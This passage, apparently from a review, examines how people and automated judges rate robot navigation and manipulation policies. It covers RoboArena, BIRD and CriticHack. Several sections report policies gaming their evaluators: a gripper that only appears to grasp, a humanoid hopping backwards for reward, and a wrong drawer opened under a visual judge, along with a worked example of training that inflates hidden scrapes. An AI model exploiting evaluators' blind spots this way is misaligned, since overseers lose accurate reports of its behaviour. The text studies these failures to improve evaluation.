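The bystanders gave their own opinions, but outsiders can also try to guess the opinion of the person who was with the robot. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) tested how well people and computer models can do this.

Sixty participants first followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot alternated between 40 seconds of normal navigation and 20 seconds of either spinning on the spot or driving away from the destination. The simulation paused shortly before and after each change, and the participant rated the robot's competence, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were, all from 1 to 5. The resulting dataset, SEAN TOGETHER, contains nearly 3,000 sets of ratings, each paired with the preceding eight seconds of movement and facial data.

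The ratings on the three questions were correlated, with every pair above 0.6 in magnitude, and a single underlying factor explained 77% of the variation. The followers seem to have based all three ratings on one general impression.

A hundred online annotators then tried to guess the ratings for 120 of these clips. Some saw only the follower's eye and mouth movements, reproduced on an artificial head. Others saw an overhead plot of the robot, the people, the follower's gaze, the nearby obstacles and the destination. A third condition showed both. Ten annotators rated each clip in each condition, and they earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

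Zhang and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. For a given rating, say 5, precision $P$ is the share of guesses of 5 that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of actual 5s that the annotator identified. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An annotator who guesses a rating of 5 ten times and is right four times has a precision of 0.4 for that rating. If the clips contained twenty actual 5s, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.27. Researchers usually average the scores for all five ratings.

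| | Competence | Surprise | Clear intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, five points | 0.17–0.19 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Annotators, face only | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Annotators, positions and map | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Annotators, both | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Best model, both | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Annotators, two categories | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Annotators who saw only the face did no better than random guessing. Adding the face to the overhead plot made their errors significantly smaller only when they rated how clear the robot's intentions were. The face did contain some information, because one model that used only facial data predicted the exact competence rating 33% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing. The annotators may have been unable to read this information from an artificial head, and might have done better with a video of a real face.

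The models did better than the annotators on the five-point F1 score, but they had learned from 2,280 rated clips. Zhang and colleagues looked at clips on which the models did much better than the annotators, or the reverse. In clips where the best type of model did better, the robot had usually kept to one main behaviour despite small interruptions, such as steering round an obstacle. In clips where the annotators did better, the robot had usually changed its behaviour, or the follower had done something unusual, such as getting in the robot's way.

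### Why the direction was easier than the exact score

For the last row of the table, Zhang and colleagues divided the ratings into low performance and everything else, with 1 and 2 counting as low for competence. The annotators' F1 score then rose from 0.29 or less to 0.69. For models tested on followers who were not in their training data, the average F1 score over the three questions rose similarly, from 0.25 to 0.62.

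Part of the increase comes from having fewer categories. If the categories are equally common, random guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.2 with five categories and 0.5 with two. On that assumption, the annotators' five-category score of 0.29 for competence covers 11% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, while their two-category score of 0.69 covers 38%. They were therefore better at judging the direction, but by less than the difference in raw scores.

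The main reason is that most wrong guesses were close. With both displays, the annotators' guesses were off by about one point on average. If five followers rate the robot 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, and an annotator guesses 2, 1, 5, 4 and 4, every guess is wrong on the five-point scale, but all five are correct when the ratings are grouped into low and not low. The F1 score on the five-point scale counts these near misses the same as mistaking a 1 for a 5.

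Followers probably also differed from each other in how they used the scale. Of two people with the same opinion of a robot, one could call it "competent" and the other "somewhat competent". An annotator who saw eight seconds of movement couldn't know which wording each person preferred, but could see that the robot was spinning on the spot.

That second judgement was easy, but the result is of limited use for choosing between robots. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their robot behave badly, so an annotator could often predict a low rating by noticing an obvious fault. If both hotel robots usually drive sensibly towards the lifts, almost all their clips could fall into the same category. Choosing between them would then depend on the finer distinctions that annotators found difficult.

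A smaller trial with a real robot was less successful. Zhang and colleagues asked 45 passers-by on a university campus to follow the robot and collected 235 sets of ratings. On the two-category version of the three questions, models trained on the virtual warehouse scored 0.55 to 0.58, and models trained on the real data scored 0.58 to 0.61. Zhang and colleagues call these results promising, but the scores are close to what guessing would give for two equally common categories, and they varied widely between followers.

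*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) later reported higher F1 scores on the virtual data, 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clear intentions. These aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores, because a rating of 3 now counted as low. The new method improved only slightly on an older type of model, which scored 0.73 and 0.71 on the same test.

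The new model ignores faces, walls and other pedestrians. It mainly uses how the robot turns and whether it gets closer to its destination, which suggests that followers' ratings depended heavily on visible progress. In *STARS*, Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026) also leave out faces, but they predict the ratings from surroundings as well as movement. Their method first learns to summarise short encounters without using any ratings, then fits a simple predictor to the summaries. They describe its performance as highly competitive.

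### Outsiders who know more than the participant

An outsider can also misjudge a follower's opinion by knowing more than the follower did. The overhead plots showed the annotators where the robot was supposed to go, but the followers didn't know this beforehand and had to look for a red cross on the floor. When the robot drove the wrong way, an annotator could see the mistake immediately, while a follower might have assumed it was taking a detour.

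Diehl and colleagues have some evidence of such a mismatch, although they collected it mainly to test a way of changing the robot's behaviour to raise predicted ratings. They showed 80 online viewers overhead clips with the destination marked and asked them to guess how competent the follower had found the robot. Half the viewers saw ten original clips that the researchers' model had correctly predicted would get low ratings, and their guesses averaged 1.96. The other half saw ten original clips that the model had wrongly predicted would get low ratings. The followers had rated the robot 4 or 5 in all ten, but the viewers' guesses averaged only 2.69.

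The viewers' ratings were therefore at least 1.3 points too low on the second set. Diehl and colleagues see this as a sign that the model can identify behaviour that an average user would want corrected, even when a particular follower didn't mind it. The model and the viewers may instead have made the same mistake, since both could compare the robot's path with a destination that the follower might not have seen yet. The ten clips exaggerate the usual error, because the researchers chose them from cases where the model had failed.

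Researchers could hide the destination from half the viewers to see how much knowing it affects their guesses. If the guesses of viewers who didn't know it were closer to the followers' ratings, researchers should give outside judges only the information that the followers had. The same precaution would make sense in the lobby, where staff watching the camera know where the lifts are but a newly arrived guest following the robot doesn't.

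## Human graders in the evaluation of learned robot policies

Several recent projects rank learned policies by having people grade hundreds or thousands of runs. Most of these evaluations involve robot arms and simulated bodies. Their figures may not apply to navigation, because a hotel delivery robot's success depends partly on what the guests around it do, while an arm putting a cup in a bowl usually works alone. The procedures apply more easily, since a hotel that asks its staff to compare two robots must also decide what the graders should know beforehand and how to turn their answers into a ranking.

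### Comparing policies at seven universities

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) compared seven policies for the same model of robot arm at seven universities. Each policy takes camera images and a written instruction, and is meant to work in places it wasn't trained in. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random. An evaluator arranges some objects in front of the arm, writes an instruction, and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The policies run on remote computers and the evaluator sees only their network addresses, not which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better, and writes down why.

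Evaluators chose their own tasks, which gave the test far more variety than a fixed list would have. They completed 612 pairwise comparisons. On every task they also ran the other five policies and scored their progress, for a total of 4,284 runs. Atreya and colleagues averaged these progress scores to get a reference ranking they call the oracle.

### Turning pairs into a ranking

The usual way to combine pairwise comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

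$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

If A wins a share $P$ of its comparisons with B, the gap between their strengths is $\ln(P/(1-P))$. A win rate of 70% gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a win rate of 50% gives a gap of zero. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 1.69. The model then predicts that A will beat C in 84% of comparisons, even if no one has compared them. With many policies, a computer looks for the strengths that make all the observed results most probable.

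Strength in this sense measures how often a policy wins, whatever the margin. Suppose Robot A outscores Robot B by 2 points on 95% of crossings, but gets stuck on the other 5% and scores 50 points less than B. Graders who judge every crossing correctly will prefer A 95% of the time, which is a large gap in strength of 2.94. Yet B is better on average, by 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 2 = 0.6 points per crossing. A ranking by preferences can therefore contradict the average score even when graders make no mistakes, which is a good reason to also collect a score for each run.

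The model also assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which isn't true if evaluators invent their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended it to sort the comparisons into hidden task categories. Policy A solves a task in a given category with probability $q_A$. A wins outright if it succeeds and B fails, which has probability $q_A(1-q_B)$.

On a moderately hard task, A might succeed 70% of the time and B 50%. A alone then succeeds in 35% of comparisons and B alone in 15%. On an easy task with the same gap in strength, the success rates might be 95.5% and 90%, so A alone succeeds in 9.5% of comparisons and B alone in 4.1%. The ratio is 7 to 3 both times. Difficulty on its own therefore changes how often there is a clear winner, but not which policy tends to win. A separate adjustment for each policy in each category can change the winner, because it allows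 one policy to be better at folding cloth and worse at opening drawers.

The model has 60 categories by default, so it must estimate 420 of these adjustments, and well over 500 unknowns in total, from 612 comparisons. To handle this many unknowns, it penalises large adjustments. Atreya and colleagues report that this version agreed best with the oracle, and that all their pairwise rankings agreed with the oracle better than a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. With only seven policies to rank, however, a small advantage for one ranking method over another may depend on one or two policies.

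The oracle is also not independent of the graders. It consists of progress scores from the same evaluators on the same tasks, and 1,224 of its 4,284 runs are the ones they had just compared. The close agreement shows that a modest number of blind preferences can replace a much more laborious round of grading, but not that the graders saw what happened. If an arm cracked a cup and the evaluators tended not to notice, both the preferences and the oracle would contain the error, and only measurements of the runs could reveal it.

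### When the preference and the score disagree

In 11% of the comparisons (about 67), the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either gave both policies the same score but still preferred one, or preferred the policy with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues print seven comments, all from comparisons with equal scores.

Several of these concern retries and hesitation. Two policies both moved a computer mouse, but one dropped it and had to pick it up again. Two others closed a drawer most of the way, and the evaluator preferred the one that went straight to the drawer because the other had turned aside to some plastic food. One evaluator marked a policy down for solving the task "by chance after multiple attempts", and another preferred quick movements to sluggish ones. In another comparison, neither policy put a cloth where it belonged, but one left it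 closer to the objects on the table. That preference probably just reflects a progress score that was too coarse.

At least for retries, these preferences mostly reflect information about the policy, though they may look like bias if the only aim is to finish the task. Suppose a good policy grasps an object on 80% of attempts and a poor one on 40%. The chance of missing twice and then succeeding is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% for the good policy and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4% for the poor one. A success on the third attempt is 4.5 times as likely to come from the poor policy, although both get full marks for progress. An evaluator who prefers a policy that succeeded on the first attempt is making a reasonable guess about how it will perform next time.

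Hesitation is harder to interpret. An arm that stops above a table may be struggling to choose between two movements, and whatever the cause, a user who wants the table cleared quickly has reason to mind the delay. A delivery robot that pauses in a hotel lobby may be letting somebody past, so hesitation may mislead graders there even if it helps them judge an arm.

Researchers could use the RoboArena data to test whether these preferences predict progress on other tasks. They could take the comparisons with equal scores and check whether the preferred policy made more progress than the other on all the remaining tasks. With 60 such comparisons, the preferred policy would have to be ahead in about 39 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A negative result wouldn't prove the evaluators wrong, because they may value a smooth or quick performance for its own sake.

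### Good and bad successes

Successful runs can differ greatly in quality. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three domain experts grade the quality of 908 successful runs. The runs came from three models that turn images and instructions into movements, on four tasks with two types of robot. The usual automatic test checks only the final state, such as whether an object has reached its target. Runs that passed it included collisions, unstable movements and objects dropped several times, and some appeared to have succeeded by luck. The experts gave poor ratings to the successful runs of one well-known model, $\pi_0$, although the model's own measures of confidence were generally high.

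Valle and colleagues also calculated 13 measures from the runs, including how abruptly the robot's commands changed. Several of these measures correlated moderately to strongly with the experts' grades, which suggests that the experts were responding at least partly to something in the movement that a computer can also detect.

Grades for successful runs aren't enough to rank policies. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of its runs and experts approve of 50% of those successes, while another succeeds in 40% and they approve of 90%. The second policy gets much better grades, but the first produces a run they approve of 40% of the time and the second only 36%. A policy that succeeds only on easy tasks would also be graded too favorably, since its few successes would probably be tidy.

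### Crowdworkers and an entry quiz

The evaluators in RoboArena operated the robots themselves. *RobotArena ∞* instead collected 8,749 comparisons from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched pairs of videos from a simulator. The videos showed six policies from different laboratories, in scenes reconstructed from real recordings.

The first ten pairs served as a quiz with known answers, and a worker had to get at least eight right to continue. Someone who picks a video at random each time has about a 5% chance of passing, someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. The quiz should exclude nearly everyone who isn't watching. But the developers deliberately chose pairs with an obvious difference, so passing is weak evidence that a worker can judge two similar policies. A quiz at the beginning also can't detect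 workers who lose concentration an hour later, but pairs with known answers scattered through the session could.

For every pair, workers had to describe what each robot did before they could choose between them. The developers report that this improved accuracy but give no figures. Writing may make people watch more carefully, or it may drive away those who want to finish quickly. Only more careful watching would help a hotel that can't choose its graders freely.

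The ranking leaves out ties. If A beats B 7 times, loses 3 times and ties 90 times, the strength gap is 0.85, the same as if A had won 70 comparisons, lost 30 and tied none. But in the first case graders usually saw no difference, and a buyer might sensibly choose the cheaper robot. Reports that use this kind of ranking should therefore include the share of ties alongside it.

Workers also saw less of each policy than the number of comparisons suggests. Six policies form 15 pairs, and the workers judged runs in 70 scenes. If there was one video of each policy per scene, there were only 1,050 different pairs of videos, with about eight answers for each. As with the six clips in the crowd-navigation experiment, extra answers reduce the error from individual workers but not the error from an unlucky run.

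The workers preferred $\pi_0$ and one other policy to the remaining four, although Valle and colleagues' experts had disliked the way $\pi_0$ succeeded. The two projects used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the model. Both results could also be right, because the workers saw failures as well as successes and would prefer a clumsy policy that usually finishes the task to an elegant one that usually fails.

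### When the outcome is hard to see

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison of human ratings with measurements. It presents BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a learner trains a policy on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. To test whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips, each showing one run. They rated completion (whether the policy achieved the task) on a five-point scale. For most clips, they also rated naturalness (whether the policy did the task in the way they expected). They saw the clips in random order, without knowing which system had produced each one.

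| Simulated tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: an arm presses buttons, opens drawers | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo: simple bodies run, hop, balance | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax: an arm feeds, washes or scratches a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
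| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

According to the paper, this is because success on the last two sets of tasks depends on things that are hard to see, such as the force of a contact or the speed of a body with a strange gait. Each set contains only a few tasks, so the intervals are wide and the exact order of the four correlations is uncertain. The correlations are also for single clips. An average over many clips of the same policy would be more accurate, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction.

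On Assistax, rating errors tended to go in the same direction. The raters gave nearly twice the benchmark score on average, because the arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, and from their viewing distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot. A rater would make the same kind of error by crediting a delivery robot with a clean crossing when it had scraped a wall out of view. One itch-scratching policy earned at least 75% of the available reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

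The disagreement on HumanoidBench seems to have a different cause. The raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark, which rewards a body for staying upright and moving forwards even if it flails. The researchers wrote two simple programs that earned a comparable reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking on the spot. Nine of the 67 learned policies scored above 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. It would be odd to count these ratings as mistakes. Also, when nearly all ratings are close to the minimum, there is little variation to correlate with anything.

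The raters were too generous about one set of tasks and much stricter than the benchmark about another. These differences nearly cancelled out across all 257 clips, where the average rating was 0.46 and the average benchmark score was 0.47, so the averages alone would make the raters seem well calibrated.

A second recent study, *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), has a possible example from walking. In it, 57 people rated policies trained by three methods for four robots. The average ratings were 3.97, 3.60 and 2.10. The methods ranked in the same order on foot slip, joint acceleration and changes in the commands. But heading error averaged about 3.3 degrees for the second method and 2.0 degrees for the third, the reverse of their order in the ratings. The comparison isn't exact, because the study measured heading only on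 walking tasks, while the ratings covered other tasks as well. Still, viewers would hardly notice a difference of 1.4 degrees, and over a 20-metre crossing it would put a robot that didn't correct itself almost half a metre further off course.

### Agreement, confidence and an automated judge

The two BIRD raters agreed quite well about completion (rank correlation 0.83) and less well about naturalness (0.54). However, they had both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for completion and 0.1 to 0.8 for naturalness, so the difference isn't firmly established, though one would expect it.

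The raters gave exactly the same completion score only 42% of the time. Two raters' scores can correlate highly but rarely match exactly if one rater is consistently stricter. This doesn't bias the comparison if both raters grade every policy, but it could decide the ranking if the strict rater grades mostly Robot A and the lenient one mostly Robot B. When a rater was shown a clip again without warning, the second completion score matched the first 84% of the time.

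Neither kind of agreement shows that the ratings are accurate, since both raters saw the same footage and could have missed the same things.

The raters' confidence was also of limited use in predicting their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.19 when they were highly confident, 0.32 when moderately confident and 0.27 when not confident. The intervals for these averages overlap considerably, but if the pattern is real, checking only the least confident ratings would miss the moderately confident ones, which had the largest average error.

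The researchers compared the raters with Claude Opus 5, a vision-language model used as an automated judge to score images from a run. The human ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy had scored low, medium or high. The model did about as well as the raters on low-scoring policies and slightly better on intermediate ones, but its average difference rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. Faults in the benchmark can't easily explain this, since they would affect both the raters and the model. A judge with this weakness would be least useful for choosing between two good policies. The same model had also written the reward functions, so it was partly judging the results of its own work.

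*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls its human study small. Both raters were authors, knew the study's purpose, and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. The benchmark scores used as ground truth can also be gamed, as the hopping humanoid shows. The claim that high-scoring policies sometimes behave bizarrely doesn't depend much on who rated them, but the exact correlations might well differ with other raters.

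### Which procedures have evidence behind them

In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommended most of the procedures used in these evaluations. Researchers have adopted many of them but have seldom tested whether they reduce error.

| Procedure | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding which policy is running | Prevents favouritism | Widely used, but none of these projects graded the same runs with and without the names |
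| Writing success criteria beforehand | Stops graders using different definitions | Advice, supported by an anecdote |
| Matching the starting conditions | Stops one policy getting the easier runs | Measured on real robots, in one laboratory |
| Test items with known answers | Excludes inattentive graders | Used by *RobotArena ∞*, without a comparison group |
| Requiring written reasons | Encourages careful watching | Reported to help, without figures |

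Starting the policies from the same conditions has the best support, because Kress-Gazit and colleagues traced all their shirt-folding failures to two of the five starting positions. They suggest overlaying a saved image on the live camera picture to put objects back in place, and alternating the policies within one session to keep the lighting the same. Guests in a lobby can't be put back in place, but staff could alternate the two robots throughout the day so that neither gets all the quiet hours. They will need more crossings to make up for the unmatched starts.

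Hiding policy names from evaluators takes little effort, so there is no good reason to wait for proof that it helps. Evaluators may still be able to identify some policies, however. Atreya and colleagues note that one type of policy in their pool was frequently inactive, and an evaluator who has run dozens of sessions might learn to recognise it. Asking evaluators to guess which policy they had just seen would show whether this happens.

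In addition to a definition of success, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps of a task. They used one to compare three policies that had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it. The policies succeeded in 15 of 18, 11 of 17 and 4 of 23 runs. The answers showed that the third policy, despite its low success rate, flipped the pancake in all 23 runs and then failed to pick it up in 18 of them, so an engineer would know what to fix. A grader who answers such questions is also less easily swayed by an overall impression, although no one seems to have measured by how much.

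RoboArena lets evaluators decide for themselves what "better" means when they state a preference. This captures qualities that nobody thought to list, but it makes a surprising result harder to explain, since two evaluators may have valued different things. An evaluation can collect both preferences and progress scores, as RoboArena does, instead of choosing between them.

The two projects also differ on who should grade. Kress-Gazit and colleagues want the same person or group to carry out all the evaluations. They don't want the graders to be the people who trained the robot, because those people know how to set up a scene so that the robot succeeds. RoboArena relies on many evaluators, whose differing standards do less harm in pairwise comparisons because each evaluator judges both policies.

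Researchers could test some of these procedures fairly cheaply with crowdworkers. The scenes in RobotArena ∞ are simulated, so the final position of every object is available and could be used to determine the right answer for many pairs of runs. Researchers could randomly ask half the workers for written reasons and the other half only for a choice. To detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%, they would need about 900 answers from each half, or somewhat more because each worker gives several. The total would still be well below the 8,749 comparisons the project has already collected.

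## Policies and automated judges trained on human judgements

When engineers train a policy to earn good ratings, graders' mistakes change what the robot does, because training favours whatever the graders overrate. Misjudging a finished policy may change its score or rank, but not the robot's behaviour.

### How training spreads an error

Suppose the hotel's robot starts with a policy that crosses the lobby cleanly 20% of the time, scrapes a wall out of the camera's view 15% of the time, and gets stuck the other 65%. A viewer rates a clean crossing 0.90 and a stuck one 0.10. A crossing with a hidden scrape gets 0.95, because the robot arrives a little sooner and nothing seems wrong. Engineers then train the policy on these ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, which is common practice. If training finds the best compromise between ratings and penalty, the share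 of each outcome changes according to

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\, e^{k r},$$

where $r$ is the rating and $k$ grows as the penalty gets weaker. The new shares are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Outcome | Rating | Before training | Light training ($k=2$) | Heavy training ($k=50$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean crossing | 0.90 | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Hidden scrape | 0.95 | 15% | 33% | 90% |
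| Stuck | 0.10 | 65% | 26% | 0% |

After light training, the robot crosses cleanly twice as often, but hidden scrapes more than double. Engineers who count only clean crossings would miss that increase. Light training makes an outcome more common if its rating is above the average for all runs, which is 0.39 here. Hidden scrapes can therefore become more common without looking better than clean crossings. Even with a rating of 0.85, their share would rise from 15% to 29%.

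Heavy training turns the small advantage of 0.05 into a large one and makes clean crossings rarer than they were at the start. If a crossing with a scrape is worth nothing to the hotel, the viewer's ratings overstate the value of an average crossing by 0.14 before training and by 0.86 after heavy training. The viewer is no less accurate than before, but now sees mostly the kind of crossing that the camera misrepresents. A policy can thus develop the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe in their theory of a judge with a partial view.

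### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

In the best-known case, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots using people's comparisons of short clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). A model learned to predict people's choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

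OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about this work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, and the developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The policy could learn this behavior without any concept of a camera. Some of the robot's early movements presumably happened to look like a grasp, people preferred those clips, and training produced more of them.

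OpenAI also reports that learning from feedback sometimes worked better than using the normal reward function, because the evaluators' feedback shaped the reward better than the function's author had. The gripper example is therefore a reason to check what evaluators can see, not to avoid human feedback.

### Accurate labels and a bad reward

A learned reward can also go wrong even when the judgements it learned from were right. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A simulated person, rather than real observers, ranked videos by the true reward, which the researchers had written, so the rankings contained little if any human error.

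A network learned from 150 of these rankings to predict the reward directly from images, and the arm trained on its predictions. After 350 rounds, training had succeeded in finding behaviour that the network scored highly, but the arm's true success rate was still near zero.

Tian and colleagues blame the way the network represented images. Their heat maps suggest that the network relied more on the robot arm and the background than on the objects. They used the same 150 rankings to teach a network which images count as similar, and rewarded the arm for matching videos of an expert. Trained this way, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as an arm trained on the true reward.

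The second method had ten expert videos that the first did not use, so the comparison isn't quite fair. However, the researchers gave the same videos to five other methods that represented images differently, and none got much above 10%, which supports their explanation. Lack of data probably also contributed, since doubling the number of rankings improved the first method slightly.

An engineer might not have noticed the problem from a test on recorded videos. The reward that failed to teach an arm the task had an average rank correlation of 0.38 with the true reward, and the one that worked had 0.59. Neither number is obviously good or bad.

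### Opening the wrong drawer

The clearest recent evidence comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a robot arm trained on an automated judge's scores would learn to do the wrong thing. The judge was Robometer, a visual reward model that estimates the probability of success from images of a run and a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer further out and did not open the middle one.

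All policies started as copies of one policy trained on demonstrations. In a simulator, the researchers trained some copies further on Robometer's scores and others on a completion reward that involves no visual judgement. This reward is the measured final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, with a maximum of 1. Each training run took 5,040 attempts.

In simulation, five runs with Robometer raised success by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Five runs with the completion reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance. A second visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, also increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

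The researchers then tested the starting policy and the policies from three training runs per reward on a real arm, without further training. The policy from each training run made 40 attempts, so each row in the table below represents 120 attempts. The researchers interleaved the first three kinds of policy in random order, and had chosen their main comparison before the first attempt.

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
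|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% | 80.8% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% | 58.3% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% | 70.8% |

The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the completion reward (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). The interval is wide, but all three Robometer runs had more of these failures (9, 11 and 9 out of 40) than any of the completion runs (3, 5 and 4). The difference in success rate was only 2.5 percentage points and could easily be chance, so success rates alone would give no reason to prefer either reward.

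Robometer had also passed the usual test of a reward model, which is whether it scores successes above failures. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy in simulation, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer. Against those, it scored the success higher just 54% of the time, compared with 91% against the others. The overall figure is the weighted average,

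$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

The many easy cases hid the few that mattered, much as a pooled error rate hid how often the viewer missed Robot B's scrapes.

According to the formula for the lobby, light training should make both successes and wrong-object failures more common, because Robometer gave them average scores of 0.64 and 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all runs. Luo and colleagues also found cases that resemble heavy training. In a restricted version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steer the arm. One training run raised the average Robometer score from 0.30 to 0.79, but wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

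Robometer's mistake probably didn't come from people, since anyone who had read the instruction would see that the wrong drawer had opened. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It apparently detected that a drawer had opened but didn't connect the instruction to a particular drawer.

The last row of the table shows a fix. After each simulated run, the computer put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, made new images and had Robometer score those, so an arm that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have done nothing. This fix needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be used for training in a real lobby. The real-arm test also covered only one task, and other tasks may have fewer plausible ways to fail.

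### Adjusting a robot to look more competent

In navigation, two papers from 2026 use predicted human ratings to change how a robot moves. Both use a causal model, which represents how some variables affect others, so that a computer can predict what would happen if the robot moved differently. Diehl and colleagues specified by hand which variables affect perceived competence, and estimated the strength of those effects from the SEAN TOGETHER ratings.

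When the model predicts a low competence rating, the method searches for the smallest change in movement that would give the robot at least a 90% chance of a high rating. It can adjust how the robot turns and how its distance to the destination changes over eight seconds. It uses only combinations that occur more than five times in the data, to avoid relying on rare behaviour.

The online viewers who guessed how competent followers had found the robot also saw an edited version of each clip, in which the robot moved as the search suggested. For the clips the model had judged correctly, their average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. For the clips the model had wrongly predicted would get low ratings, it rose from 2.69 to 3.42. The first increase, of 1.63 points, is large, but the paper reports it as 83%, and percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

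People's ratings agreed with the model's choices, which is better evidence than a higher prediction from the same model would be. But in the edited clips the robot moved straight towards the marked destination, so the model and the viewers may both have been responding to visible progress. In the second set, the followers had already given high ratings, so there may have been nothing to fix.

The study didn't measure task performance, and couldn't have done so realistically, because the follower and the other pedestrians kept their original movements and didn't react to the robot's new path. In one clip, the follower was left further and further behind. In another, the robot headed for a wall because the model has no information about walls. Viewers would presumably judge a real robot differently after seeing it hit a wall.

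In the second paper, *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) put a reduced version of the same model on a real service robot in the corridors around their laboratory. The robot's ordinary software drove it by default. If the model predicted less than a 50% chance that the robot would look competent over the next eight seconds, the model took over the speed and steering for one second, then made a new prediction. The researchers compared ten runs with the model's adjustments to ten ordinary runs in each of three settings.

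| Ordinary → adjusted | Straight | Corner | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path efficiency (1 = straight line) | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.97 |
| Share of time almost stationary | 1% → 6% | 47% → 11% | 12% → 8% |
| Unnecessary turning per metre | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.14 | 1.41 → 0.05 |
| Predicted competence | 93% → 81% | 25% → 65% | 74% → 88% |

With obstacles, the adjusted robot did better on every measure. At corners, it stopped much less but took a less direct path. The paper lists unnecessary turning at corners among the improvements, but its table shows that this turning increased. On straight runs, the adjustments made the results slightly worse and lowered the predicted competence they were meant to raise.

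These are measurements of task performance, which the first study lacked, but the most important ones are missing. The researchers counted only runs that reached the goal, apart from one near miss, so the table can't show whether the adjustments made the robot fail more often. They also don't report travel time, although the model could drive at no more than 0.1 m/s, a speed at which crossing a 20-metre lobby would take over three minutes. The robot sometimes moved towards or close to a wall, and the paper proposes a safety filter that would allow adjustments only where there is enough free space.

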